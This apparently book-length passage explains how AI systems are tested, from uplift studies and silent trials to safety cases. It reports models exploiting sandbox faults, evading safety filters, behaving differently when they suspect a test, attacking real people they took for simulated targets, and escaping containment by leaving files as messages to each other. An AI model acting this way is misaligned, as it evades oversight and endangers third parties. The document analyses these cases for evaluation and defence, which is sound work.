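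A figure in hours measures how long the first person takes to find a bypass. If that person publishes it, others can use it in minutes until the developer closes the gap. The 40-fold improvement is real progress, but several hours of expert work is not much of an obstacle to a well-funded group.

Safeguards also block some harmless requests, so an assessor has to measure both kinds of error, as with the fraud tool. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. An assessor would need to run both versions on the same harmful and harmless requests to tell which.

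### Comparing people with and without the model

A model may give correct advice about a dangerous task without making anyone better at it, because the same advice is in a library or because the hard part is done by hand. An *uplift study* compares how well people do the task with and without the model. It aims to measure *marginal risk*, the risk an algorithm adds beyond what existing means allow.

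*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 novices who carried out tasks in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to a group that could use AI models and 76 to a group that relied on the internet.

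Four people in the AI group completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

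The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. If the models had really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The models were also from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

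Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with specialists instead of novices, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, about viruses that infect bacteria or about rare-earth elements. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

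These estimates suggest that the model saved specialists a lot of time. They are less reliable than a comparison with a control group, because people are poor judges of what they would have managed without it. The low feasibility scores suggest that faster work had not yet produced workable plans.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the results did not put Mythos 5.2 in the company's next category of biological risk, but objected that it was unclear what result would have. The lack of a clear threshold is a serious weakness. The benefits agency set its 2.5% limit before seeing any supplier's figures, and a developer should likewise set a limit for an uplift study before seeing the results, even if that limit is harder to choose.

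A clear difference in a well-run uplift study shows that the model helps people like the participants with tasks like those in the study. If a large study finds no difference, the assessor can rule out a big effect for those people. Neither result transfers automatically from novices to experts, or from one model to its successor.

### Testing how a model behaves

A model can cause harm even when its user is not hostile. Developers increasingly deploy models as *agents*, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, and an agent may do something its user did not want. To test for this, assessors set up situations in which the model could misbehave and count how often it does.

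Pogorelec describes one such test of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. The model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, about the same as Opus 5.5 (3.3%) and apparently a large improvement on the older Mythos 5 (39%).

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be under test, makes general-purpose AI models difficult to assess. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. When AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend, in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

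Anthropic's own measure comes closer to showing whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considers it. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company examined the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour, then scored how far a sense of being tested seemed to influence a real choice. The score reached the level that counts as influence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

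Some simple algebra shows why this weakens a reassuring result. Let *a* be the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, *q* its rate of misconduct in those cases and *r* its rate in all the others. Then:

measured rate = *aq* + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests as tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 40% of the rest. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.05 × 40%, or 2%. If nothing in real use makes the model suspect a test, its rate of misbehaviour there is 40%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

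These figures are invented, and *q* and *r* may be nearly equal for a real model. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether *q* and *r* are close. In the sandbox tests, Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 despite a lower awareness score, which weakly suggests that awareness does not fully explain the improvement. But a score of 36% is still high enough that awareness could matter.

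Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. In its written reasoning, the model frequently concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

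Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a test as important evidence, even though a developer might dismiss it because the model "thought it was a simulation". This is sensible because a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation after release. Good behaviour in a test, however, is weaker evidence than it looks.

cheema wants developers to report how much awareness changes behaviour and in which direction. The obvious method is to compare transcripts where the model seemed aware with those where it did not, but the two sets may involve different situations. A better experiment would use the same situation in more and less realistic forms and compare the model's behaviour.

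Monitoring a model's use in ordinary work also provides useful evidence, because the tasks are real. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 before release and found that the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. This figure includes only the cases that the monitoring caught, and staff may use a model differently from the public.

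Evaluators cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal its intentions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in writing, which is one reason to examine its internal activity as well.

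### What developers and governments disclose

Much of what outsiders know about these tests comes from reports that developers publish when they release a model. The value of a reassuring result depends on how long the testers had, which version they could use and how they tested it, so a good report should cover all three. The table compares Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with the Frontier AI Trends Report, in which AISI summarises its research on many companies' models.

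| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model with two levels of safeguards | More than 30 advanced systems |
| Time | Results mostly from the final stage of training; the overview of outside testing gives no number of days | Two years of research in all; the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak |
| Access | Versions with and without safeguards; outside testers may get versions with or without training against harmful behaviour | For cyber tests, the open internet and some safety filters switched off |
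| Method | Mostly the company's own tests, in seven areas, with some outside testing | A range of methods, in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology |

Anthropic's report is much more useful to someone deciding about a particular model. It is more than 200 pages long and includes results unfavourable to the company. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. It also disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a fault in a sandbox to read files outside it. But the company has a commercial interest in the release and ran most of the tests itself.

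AISI does not sell the models it tests, and it can compare companies. Its report is more useful for understanding how the whole field is changing than for judging whether one model is ready for release. The institute tested more than 30 systems in two years, or over one a month, but readers cannot tell from that average how long it had with each one.

Outsiders have begun to check developers' reports on their models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that report with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google on how transparent they are and how far an outsider could verify them. Such comparisons would be easier if every developer stated, for each important test, which version of the model it used, which safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, and how many hours people spent trying to get a worse result.

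## Testing with real users before full release

Most of the tests described so far examine an algorithm by itself. In practice, someone has to give it the right information, understand the output and decide how to act on it, so an accurate algorithm can still lead to bad decisions.

This can happen in several ways. People leave out facts because they do not know which ones matter. They may trust the output so much that they stop looking for their own evidence, which researchers call *automation bias*. They may also ignore the output because most earlier alerts were false. A tool can also create so much extra work that staff rush every case.

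The benefits agency's tool flags 2,780 claims a year, of which 800 are fraudulent and 1,980 honest. If caseworkers recognise three-quarters of the frauds and wrongly conclude that 10% of the flagged honest claimants cheated, the agency catches 600 frauds and accuses 198 honest people. If the caseworkers come to trust the tool more and misjudge 30% of the honest claimants, the agency accuses 594, although the tool's error rates have not changed. Overwork could have the same effect. The tool flags about 11 claims each working day. If each takes two hours to check, the agency needs three full-time caseworkers, and if it can spare only one, that person will make hurried decisions.

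Little published evidence shows how often such things happen. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of medical AI after the development stage and included only 18. The problems in those studies included signs of automation bias, extra work for staff and tools that did not fit how a clinic ran. Few of the studies followed a tool in live use, and radiology was over-represented.

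### Medical advice from chatbots

A large randomised study shows how much accuracy can disappear between a model and its user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do when they fall ill at home. (Bean also led the review of benchmarks described earlier.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the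 National Health Service's. Each person completed at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another AI model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| An AI "patient" consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
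| People consulting the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they were worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34.5% of chatbot users had named one, about 48% of the control group would have done so.

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, mainly because users had not given them all the necessary information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of that information, and in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later.

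The larger loss came afterwards, when people had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. A chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were correct, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

In one pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, although the paper treats the different advice as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started, but a test that gives the model a complete description can't show whether the model would ask.

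Tests without real users did not predict these failures. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. The AI patients were not a good substitute for people either, because how often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did.

The study has limits. The participants were acting, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or be too frightened to describe it well. Going to the right place matters more than naming the illness, and the chatbots did no harm on that measure. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asks better questions could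 recover much of the first loss, and a developer can test this by running the same kind of study before release.

Professional training does not remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite work by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

### Increasing exposure in steps

An organisation can look for these problems while few people are exposed to them. The table lists four live tests, each exposing people to more risk or relying on less checking than the one before.

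| Test | Question | Main cost | Ethical conditions | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Does the tool work on current cases, with this office's data? | Staff time to establish the right answers | Lawful use of the data; a rule for emergencies that only the tool has noticed | Errors above the limits, or inputs that arrive late or not at all |
| Small supervised study | What do users do with the output? | A second person to check every decision | Users know they are in a study; nothing happens to anyone until the check is complete | Users accept too many wrong outputs or cannot keep up with the work |
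| Randomised trial | Are people better off than they would be without the tool? | Large numbers of people, and often years | Real doubt about which option is better; ethics review; safety checks part-way through | The trial cannot rule out an unacceptable increase in harm |
| Staged release | Does the tool stay safe as more people use it with less checking? | Slower growth and continued monitoring | A quick way to complain, to reach a person and to reverse a decision | A severe harm, or an error rate above the limit for that stage |

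A low-risk tool may not need all four tests. The order is useful because each one can reveal a fault that would make the next dangerous or a waste of money.

### Silent trials

Silent trials, such as the two of the revised sepsis model in the Boston area, can catch faults that tests on old data miss, because live cases reach the model through the same software and in the same form as they will after launch.

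*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an obstruction is the cause of an infant's swollen kidney. In development its AUC was 0.90. When the researchers ran it silently on new patients, the AUC fell to 0.50, the same as guessing. They found that the infants' ages, the image format, and the mix of left and right kidneys affected had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

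Silent running also exposes mistakes in how developers selected their cases. *DEPLOYR* describes software for running models inside hospital records. It gives the example of developers who excluded patients based on information that was not yet available when the model made its prediction, so the live model has to score those patients too.

A hospital can use a silent trial to choose settings as well as to look for faults. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The software can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to decide which ones should move an X-ray to the front of the queue. They ran it silently on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors, and separately on 1,282 X-rays from patients known to have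 had lung cancer.

| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers given priority | Share of all requested X-rays given priority |
|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 chosen by clinicians, using the data | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 that seemed significant | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The clinicians preferred the middle option. Adding the last nine abnormalities would have caught 18 more of the 1,282 cancers, but it would also have given priority to more than a third of all X-rays, so none of them would have moved through the queue much faster.

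The trial is good evidence about workload but weaker evidence about missed cancers, because nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. The researchers assumed that 1% did. This was easier than checking and probably close to the true figure, but it meant they could not find cancers that the software missed in those patients. A radiologist had also already noticed something about each of the known cancers. Some of the researchers worked for companies that supplied the software.

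*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist for running silent trials. Adelaide University's statement about the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), describes "huge variations" in how researchers conduct the trials and what they measure. A buyer told that a product has passed a silent trial should therefore ask how long the trial ran, who established the right answers, and what result would have counted as a failure.

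The ethical requirements are light because the output reaches nobody. The Manchester hospitals treated their trial as a service evaluation, which did not need formal ethical approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* advises that a silent trial in the United States usually qualifies for a faster ethics review, though the reviewers must decide whether the software counts as a medical device. However, if the software detects an emergency that the doctors have missed, a patient could die because nobody alerts them. Researchers need a rule for this before they start, such as having a doctor outside the study check the most alarming results each day.

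At the benefits agency, a silent trial could settle whether the tool exceeds the 2.5% limit for people with irregular earnings. The first test measured a rate of 4% for this group, but included only 400 of their claims. If the group makes up 8% of honest claimants, as it did in that test, three months of live claims would include nearly 2,000 from these people. A measured rate of 4% would then have a confidence interval of about 3.1% to 4.9%, entirely above the limit, and the supplier could no longer blame the sample size.

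### Small supervised studies

A silent trial does not show how people react to the output. To learn this, the agency could give the tool to ten caseworkers and have a senior colleague check each decision before it affects the claimant.

The study should include some claims that the tool has flagged but experienced staff know to be honest. The agency could show the flag to half of the caseworkers and hide it from the rest. If those who see the flag call 12% of these claimants fraudulent and the others only 4%, the flag is causing false accusations. The agency should also time the work and observe whether caseworkers read the files.

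Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, began the supervised stage of a pilot in Utah in January 2026. Physicians were to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients before any renewal was issued, and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

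The same results include a higher figure of 97%, the share of cases where either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also send the second physician a random sample of the approved renewals. It would also help if some physicians decided before seeing the AI's recommendation.

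Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot in April 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good defence of the supervised stage, but it does not help to justify the next stage, in which patients receive their prescriptions before a physician reviews them.

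### Randomised trials and the Swedish screening study

A randomised trial compares people who get the tool with similar people who do not, so it can show whether the tool makes people better off. Few AI devices cleared by regulators have been tested in such a trial.

The Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography screening is among the largest such trials. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The trial compared this with a method in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious findings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for 105,934 women, whom the researchers assigned to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

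The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. This is a good measure because the AI's output cannot easily influence it. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass only if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers.

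| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was an estimated 12% lower than the standard rate (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so the AI met the researchers' standard for acceptable safety. But the interval includes both a fall and a rise in interval cancers, so the trial does not establish that the AI prevents them.

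The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but should be interpreted with care. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises an earlier analysis in which screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78%. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, in which case finding them did not benefit the women. The paper's expert panel thinks this explanation is unlikely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would give a firmer answer.

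The benefit to the hospitals is clearer, because the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% without a significant rise in false positives. These results give a screening programme short of radiologists good reason to adopt it, at least if the programme's equipment and patients resemble Sweden's.

MASAI also shows why developers avoid such trials. It took more than four years from the first woman's enrolment to the final publication, and software can go through many versions in that time. But the researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which checked that cancer detection had not declined. A developer who updates the software can run the new version alongside the one that passed, without using its results, and repeat the trial only if the two often disagree.

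Randomised trials are possible outside medicine. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), guidance for police forces in England and Wales, calls them the most robust way to measure an AI tool's effects. Where a trial isn't feasible, it suggests comparing changes over time in groups with and without the tool. It also tells forces to check whether staff accept the tool's output without questioning it. But the guidance places this work after the decision to extend a tool's use, when a force will find it harder to stop using it.

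The benefits agency would do better to assign some teams to use the tool and others to work as before. Staff who do not know which team handled a claim would then judge the results. Assigning whole teams prevents a caseworker from applying the tool's habits to claims handled without it. However, the trial would need a very large number of claims to detect a benefit reliably. Suppose it included all 100,000 claims, half on each side, and that in a year the teams without the tool would confirm 200 frauds and the teams with it 250. The trial would have only about a two-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and less once the agency allowed for similarities within teams. The agency may have to accept weaker evidence of benefit and concentrate on measuring false accusations.

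### Utah's acne pilot

A *staged release* lets more people use an algorithm as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah began such a release of an AI from the company Nolla Health, which issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
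2. In the stage that covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The pilot ends in October 2027. It is open only to adults, excludes severe acne and offers no pills. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured questions to choose from pre-approved treatments, so it cannot invent a prescription. These restrictions probably improve safety more than the reviews do, because they limit how much damage a mistake can cause. Utah has relaxed some of its rules for the company, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that this is not an endorsement or approval of the technology.

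Whether 100 and 500 patients are enough depends on how rare an error the state wants to find. The table assumes that the physician recognises every error and that errors in different patients are independent.

| True rate of errors | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
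| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first stage is very likely to expose an AI that makes frequent mistakes, but has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a problem that affects one patient in 100. By the rule of three, 100 patients without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 that it is below about 0.6%. If 10,000 people then used the service, a rate just under 0.6% would mean nearly 60 wrong prescriptions. That may be tolerable for an acne cream but would be far too many for a drug that can kill.

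Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. Two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams, so the reviewers need to separate differences of opinion from dangerous mistakes. If the reviewers disagree with four of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. With 20 disagreements in 500, the range narrows to about 2.5% to 6%.

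The third stage could be slow to reveal a rare problem. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, of which one is dangerous, and a physician reviews 50 at random. The physician would need about 14 weeks to have an even chance of seeing a dangerous prescription, and by then about 14 patients would have received one. The physician should choose some cases deliberately, such as patients with unusual answers or blurred photographs, and keep the random sample for estimating the overall rate.

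The chatbot study helps show a weakness in all three stages. If a patient does not mention an allergy, a physician reviewing the same photographs and answers will probably approve the same wrong cream. A same-day review also cannot detect a skin reaction that starts a week later. Nolla could find these errors by phoning a random group of patients after a month, including those who stopped using the cream without complaining, and asking what happened.

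## Writing the safety case

Once the benefits agency has its test results, someone still has to explain why they show that the tool is safe enough for its intended use, or admit that they don't. A *safety case* is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes such arguments as "defensible", which ought to mean that a sceptical reader can find the exact step to dispute.

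A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this tool is safe enough for caseworkers to use as a prompt". The author then lists the smaller claims that must hold for the top claim to be true, with the evidence for each. The author also records the assumptions behind the evidence and the *defeaters*, which are doubts that would invalidate a claim if they proved right.

A folder of results leaves out the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume with the claim they are investigating. The agency knows that the tool wrongly flagged 100 of 5,000 honest claims in a test, and it wants to claim that the tool will wrongly flag at most 2.5% of honest claimants next year. This follows only if next year's claims resemble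 the past claims used in the test, staff decided those past claims correctly, and the supplier had never seen them.

Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. British nuclear operators were early users. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and from 1992 Britain required every offshore operator to submit a safety case to the regulator. Each operator had to argue that its own platform was safe, not just follow a list of rules. Railway operators and military aviation organizations also adopted the practice.

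The use of safety cases for AI is recent. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that publications rose sharply from 2024. They also explain that the older method does not transfer easily to AI because engineers design an aircraft's controls to a specification and can analyse how each part fails, whereas developers discover much of what an AI model can do after they have trained it.

### A case for the benefits tool

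The agency's top claim is that the tool is safe enough to use for one year as a prompt for trained caseworkers, on all its benefit claims. The agency has error rates from its test on old benefit claims. Suppose also that an engineer tried and failed to make the software stop a payment without a caseworker, and that a supervised study found that caseworkers who saw a flag accused no more honest people than those who did not.

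| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool wrongly flags at most 2.5% of honest claimants | 100 of 5,000 honest claims flagged: 2%, with an interval of 1.6% to 2.4% | Next year's claims resemble those in the test | A new claim form or payroll format |
| 2. The same limit holds in every group named in advance | People with irregular earnings: 16 of 400 flagged, or 4% | Staff judged this group's claims correctly | A rate above 2.5% in any of the groups |
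| 3. No payment stops without a caseworker's decision | The engineer's reading of the code and attempts to get around it | No other software can stop a payment | A route the engineer did not know about |
| 4. Caseworkers judge flagged claims for themselves | The supervised study | They will have as much time per claim as in the study | One person doing the work of three |
| 5. The agency has found the serious hazards | The analyses of parts and instructions, and the comments of claimants who checked them | The claimants consulted had varied experiences of the agency | A serious harm that nobody listed |

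The fifth claim is easy to forget, but without it the other four show only that the tool avoids the harms the agency thought of. It is also the hardest to support, because no test can prove that the list of harms is complete. The agency can describe how it searched for harms and who helped, and then treat any complaint about an unlisted harm as a reason to reopen the case.

The second claim is false on the best estimate, so the top claim fails too, because it depends on all five. A comfortable pass on the overall error rate can't make up for a failure in one group. If the group makes up 8% of honest claimants, as it did in the test, the tool would wrongly flag about 317 of them a year, but the limit allows 198.

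The supplier can still object that 400 claims are too few to be sure, but the case fails until the agency has better evidence.

### Changing the tool or narrowing the claim

The agency can repair the case by changing the tool. If the 16 files show that averaged wages caused most of the wrong flags, the supplier could make the tool use weekly wages instead. The agency would then need fresh claims from this group, because it chose the change by studying the old ones. If the error rate falls to 1%, about 600 honest claims would be enough to put the whole interval below 2.5%, but if it falls only to 2%, the agency would need about 3,000.

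The repair also affects the first claim in the safety case, since the 5,000 test claims went through the old version of the tool. The agency should at least run them through the new version and find out why any result changed. That would catch a new fault with little effort, though it can't replace a test on fresh claims.

The other repair is to narrow the top claim to "all benefit claims except those from people with irregular earnings". Without that group, the test produced 84 wrong flags among 4,600 honest claims, or 1.8%, with an interval of about 1.4% to 2.2%. The agency doesn't need to test the error rate again, but the case now needs a sixth claim, that the agency can recognise these people before the tool scores them. If the agency's software misses one in ten, the tool will still score about 790 honest people in the group each year and wrongly flag about 32. The agency also has to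 decide how to check the excluded claims. Caseworkers could keep choosing which ones to investigate, as they do now, but a manager might have staff investigate them all because the tool can't assess them.

Narrowing a claim after a bad result can be cheating. It is acceptable here because the agency named the group before the test and the exclusion changes what happens to real claimants. Defining a new group to exclude just the 16 files that went wrong would not be acceptable, because any tool could pass that way.

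A promise that staff will "take particular care" with irregular earnings would not fix the problem unless the agency had evidence that they do so. The supervised study might provide that evidence if it included enough claims with irregular earnings.

### Arguments for general-purpose models

The agency's case depends on a narrow use and a measurable error. General-purpose models usually have neither, so their developers argue in other ways. Lee and colleagues classify many overlapping kinds of claim and argument, three of which are especially important for these models.

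A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. The evidence has to come from capability tests with safeguards removed and a record of how hard the testers tried. The weakest step is concluding that nobody can get the model to do something because the testers could not. That conclusion could be wrong if the model deliberately underperformed or if someone uses a new tool. Developers also lose this argument as models improve. For example, no developer could argue that a model like Mythos 5.2 is unable to find software vulnerabilities, since it rediscovered nearly 90% of those in Anthropic's benchmark.

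Lee and colleagues separate a model's own inability from limits that people impose on it, such as cutting off its internet access. If a filter makes the model refuse, for example, the developer has to show that the filter works, and tests of the model's knowledge are irrelevant.

If a model is capable of harm, its developer can still argue that the safeguards are sufficient. The developer may train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests, restrict its tools and monitor what it does. The evidence comes from red-teaming each safeguard, red-teaming all of them together, and showing that someone can respond to an alarm in time. The weakest step is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets past both when their failures are unrelated, but one in 100 does when they miss the same attacks.

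OpenAI had a failure of this kind in July 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the company's models escaped a closed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One barrier separated the AI agents from each other and another separated them from the internet. The models got past both through the same internal service, which stored software components. They left files there as messages to each other and used the service to reach the internet. A safety case that counted these as two separate barriers would have overstated how much protection they gave.

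The third argument is that risk is no higher than with some reference system, such as the previous model, a search engine or a human expert. Supporting this claim about marginal risk requires testing both systems on the same tasks and setting a limit on how much worse the new one may be. Failing to find a difference is not enough. The laboratory study of novices and viruses, for example, was too small to support a claim that AI added little. The Swedish mammography trial made the comparison properly by specifying in advance how large an increase in missed cancers its results had to rule out.

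The weakest step is the choice of reference. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims often used a reference without stating whether anyone had shown it to be safe. The reference can also drift. If each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the last, ten releases could raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level, even if every safety case is technically sound. Developers can avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed reference as well as with the previous model.

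All three arguments can become outdated. If a supplier updates the language model a benefits office uses without notice, the evidence describes a different model from the one in use. Lee and colleagues want every safety case to specify which changes require a new check. They also found that many cases did not specify how recent or independent their evidence was, which makes it hard to tell whether the evidence still applies.

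### The Nimrod

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them already know the conclusion they are supposed to reach. Someone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and can nearly always find some.

On 2 September 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had just refuelled in mid-air, and fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe. The danger came from the aircraft's design and from modifications made decades earlier. The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before the fire, should have exposed it.

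Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review of the loss and published it in 2009. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on the safety case for the defence ministry's Nimrod team, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review found the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. When BAE presented its part as finished, it had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ supported signing it off without reading BAE's reports.

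The Nimrod's thirty years of flights showed that a fire of this kind was rare, but the safety case was meant to establish whether one was possible and what would happen if it started. An agency could make the same mistake by trusting a fraud tool because another office had used it for years "without problems", if that office only counted the complaints it received.

The Haddon-Cave review proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to what might go wrong. It also recommended making them short, easy to understand and written with the people who operate the equipment. The new name alone would probably change little. The other proposals are more useful, because a caseworker could read a four-page case for the benefits tool and notice that nobody has time to make the phone calls.

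### Making the author's bias matter less

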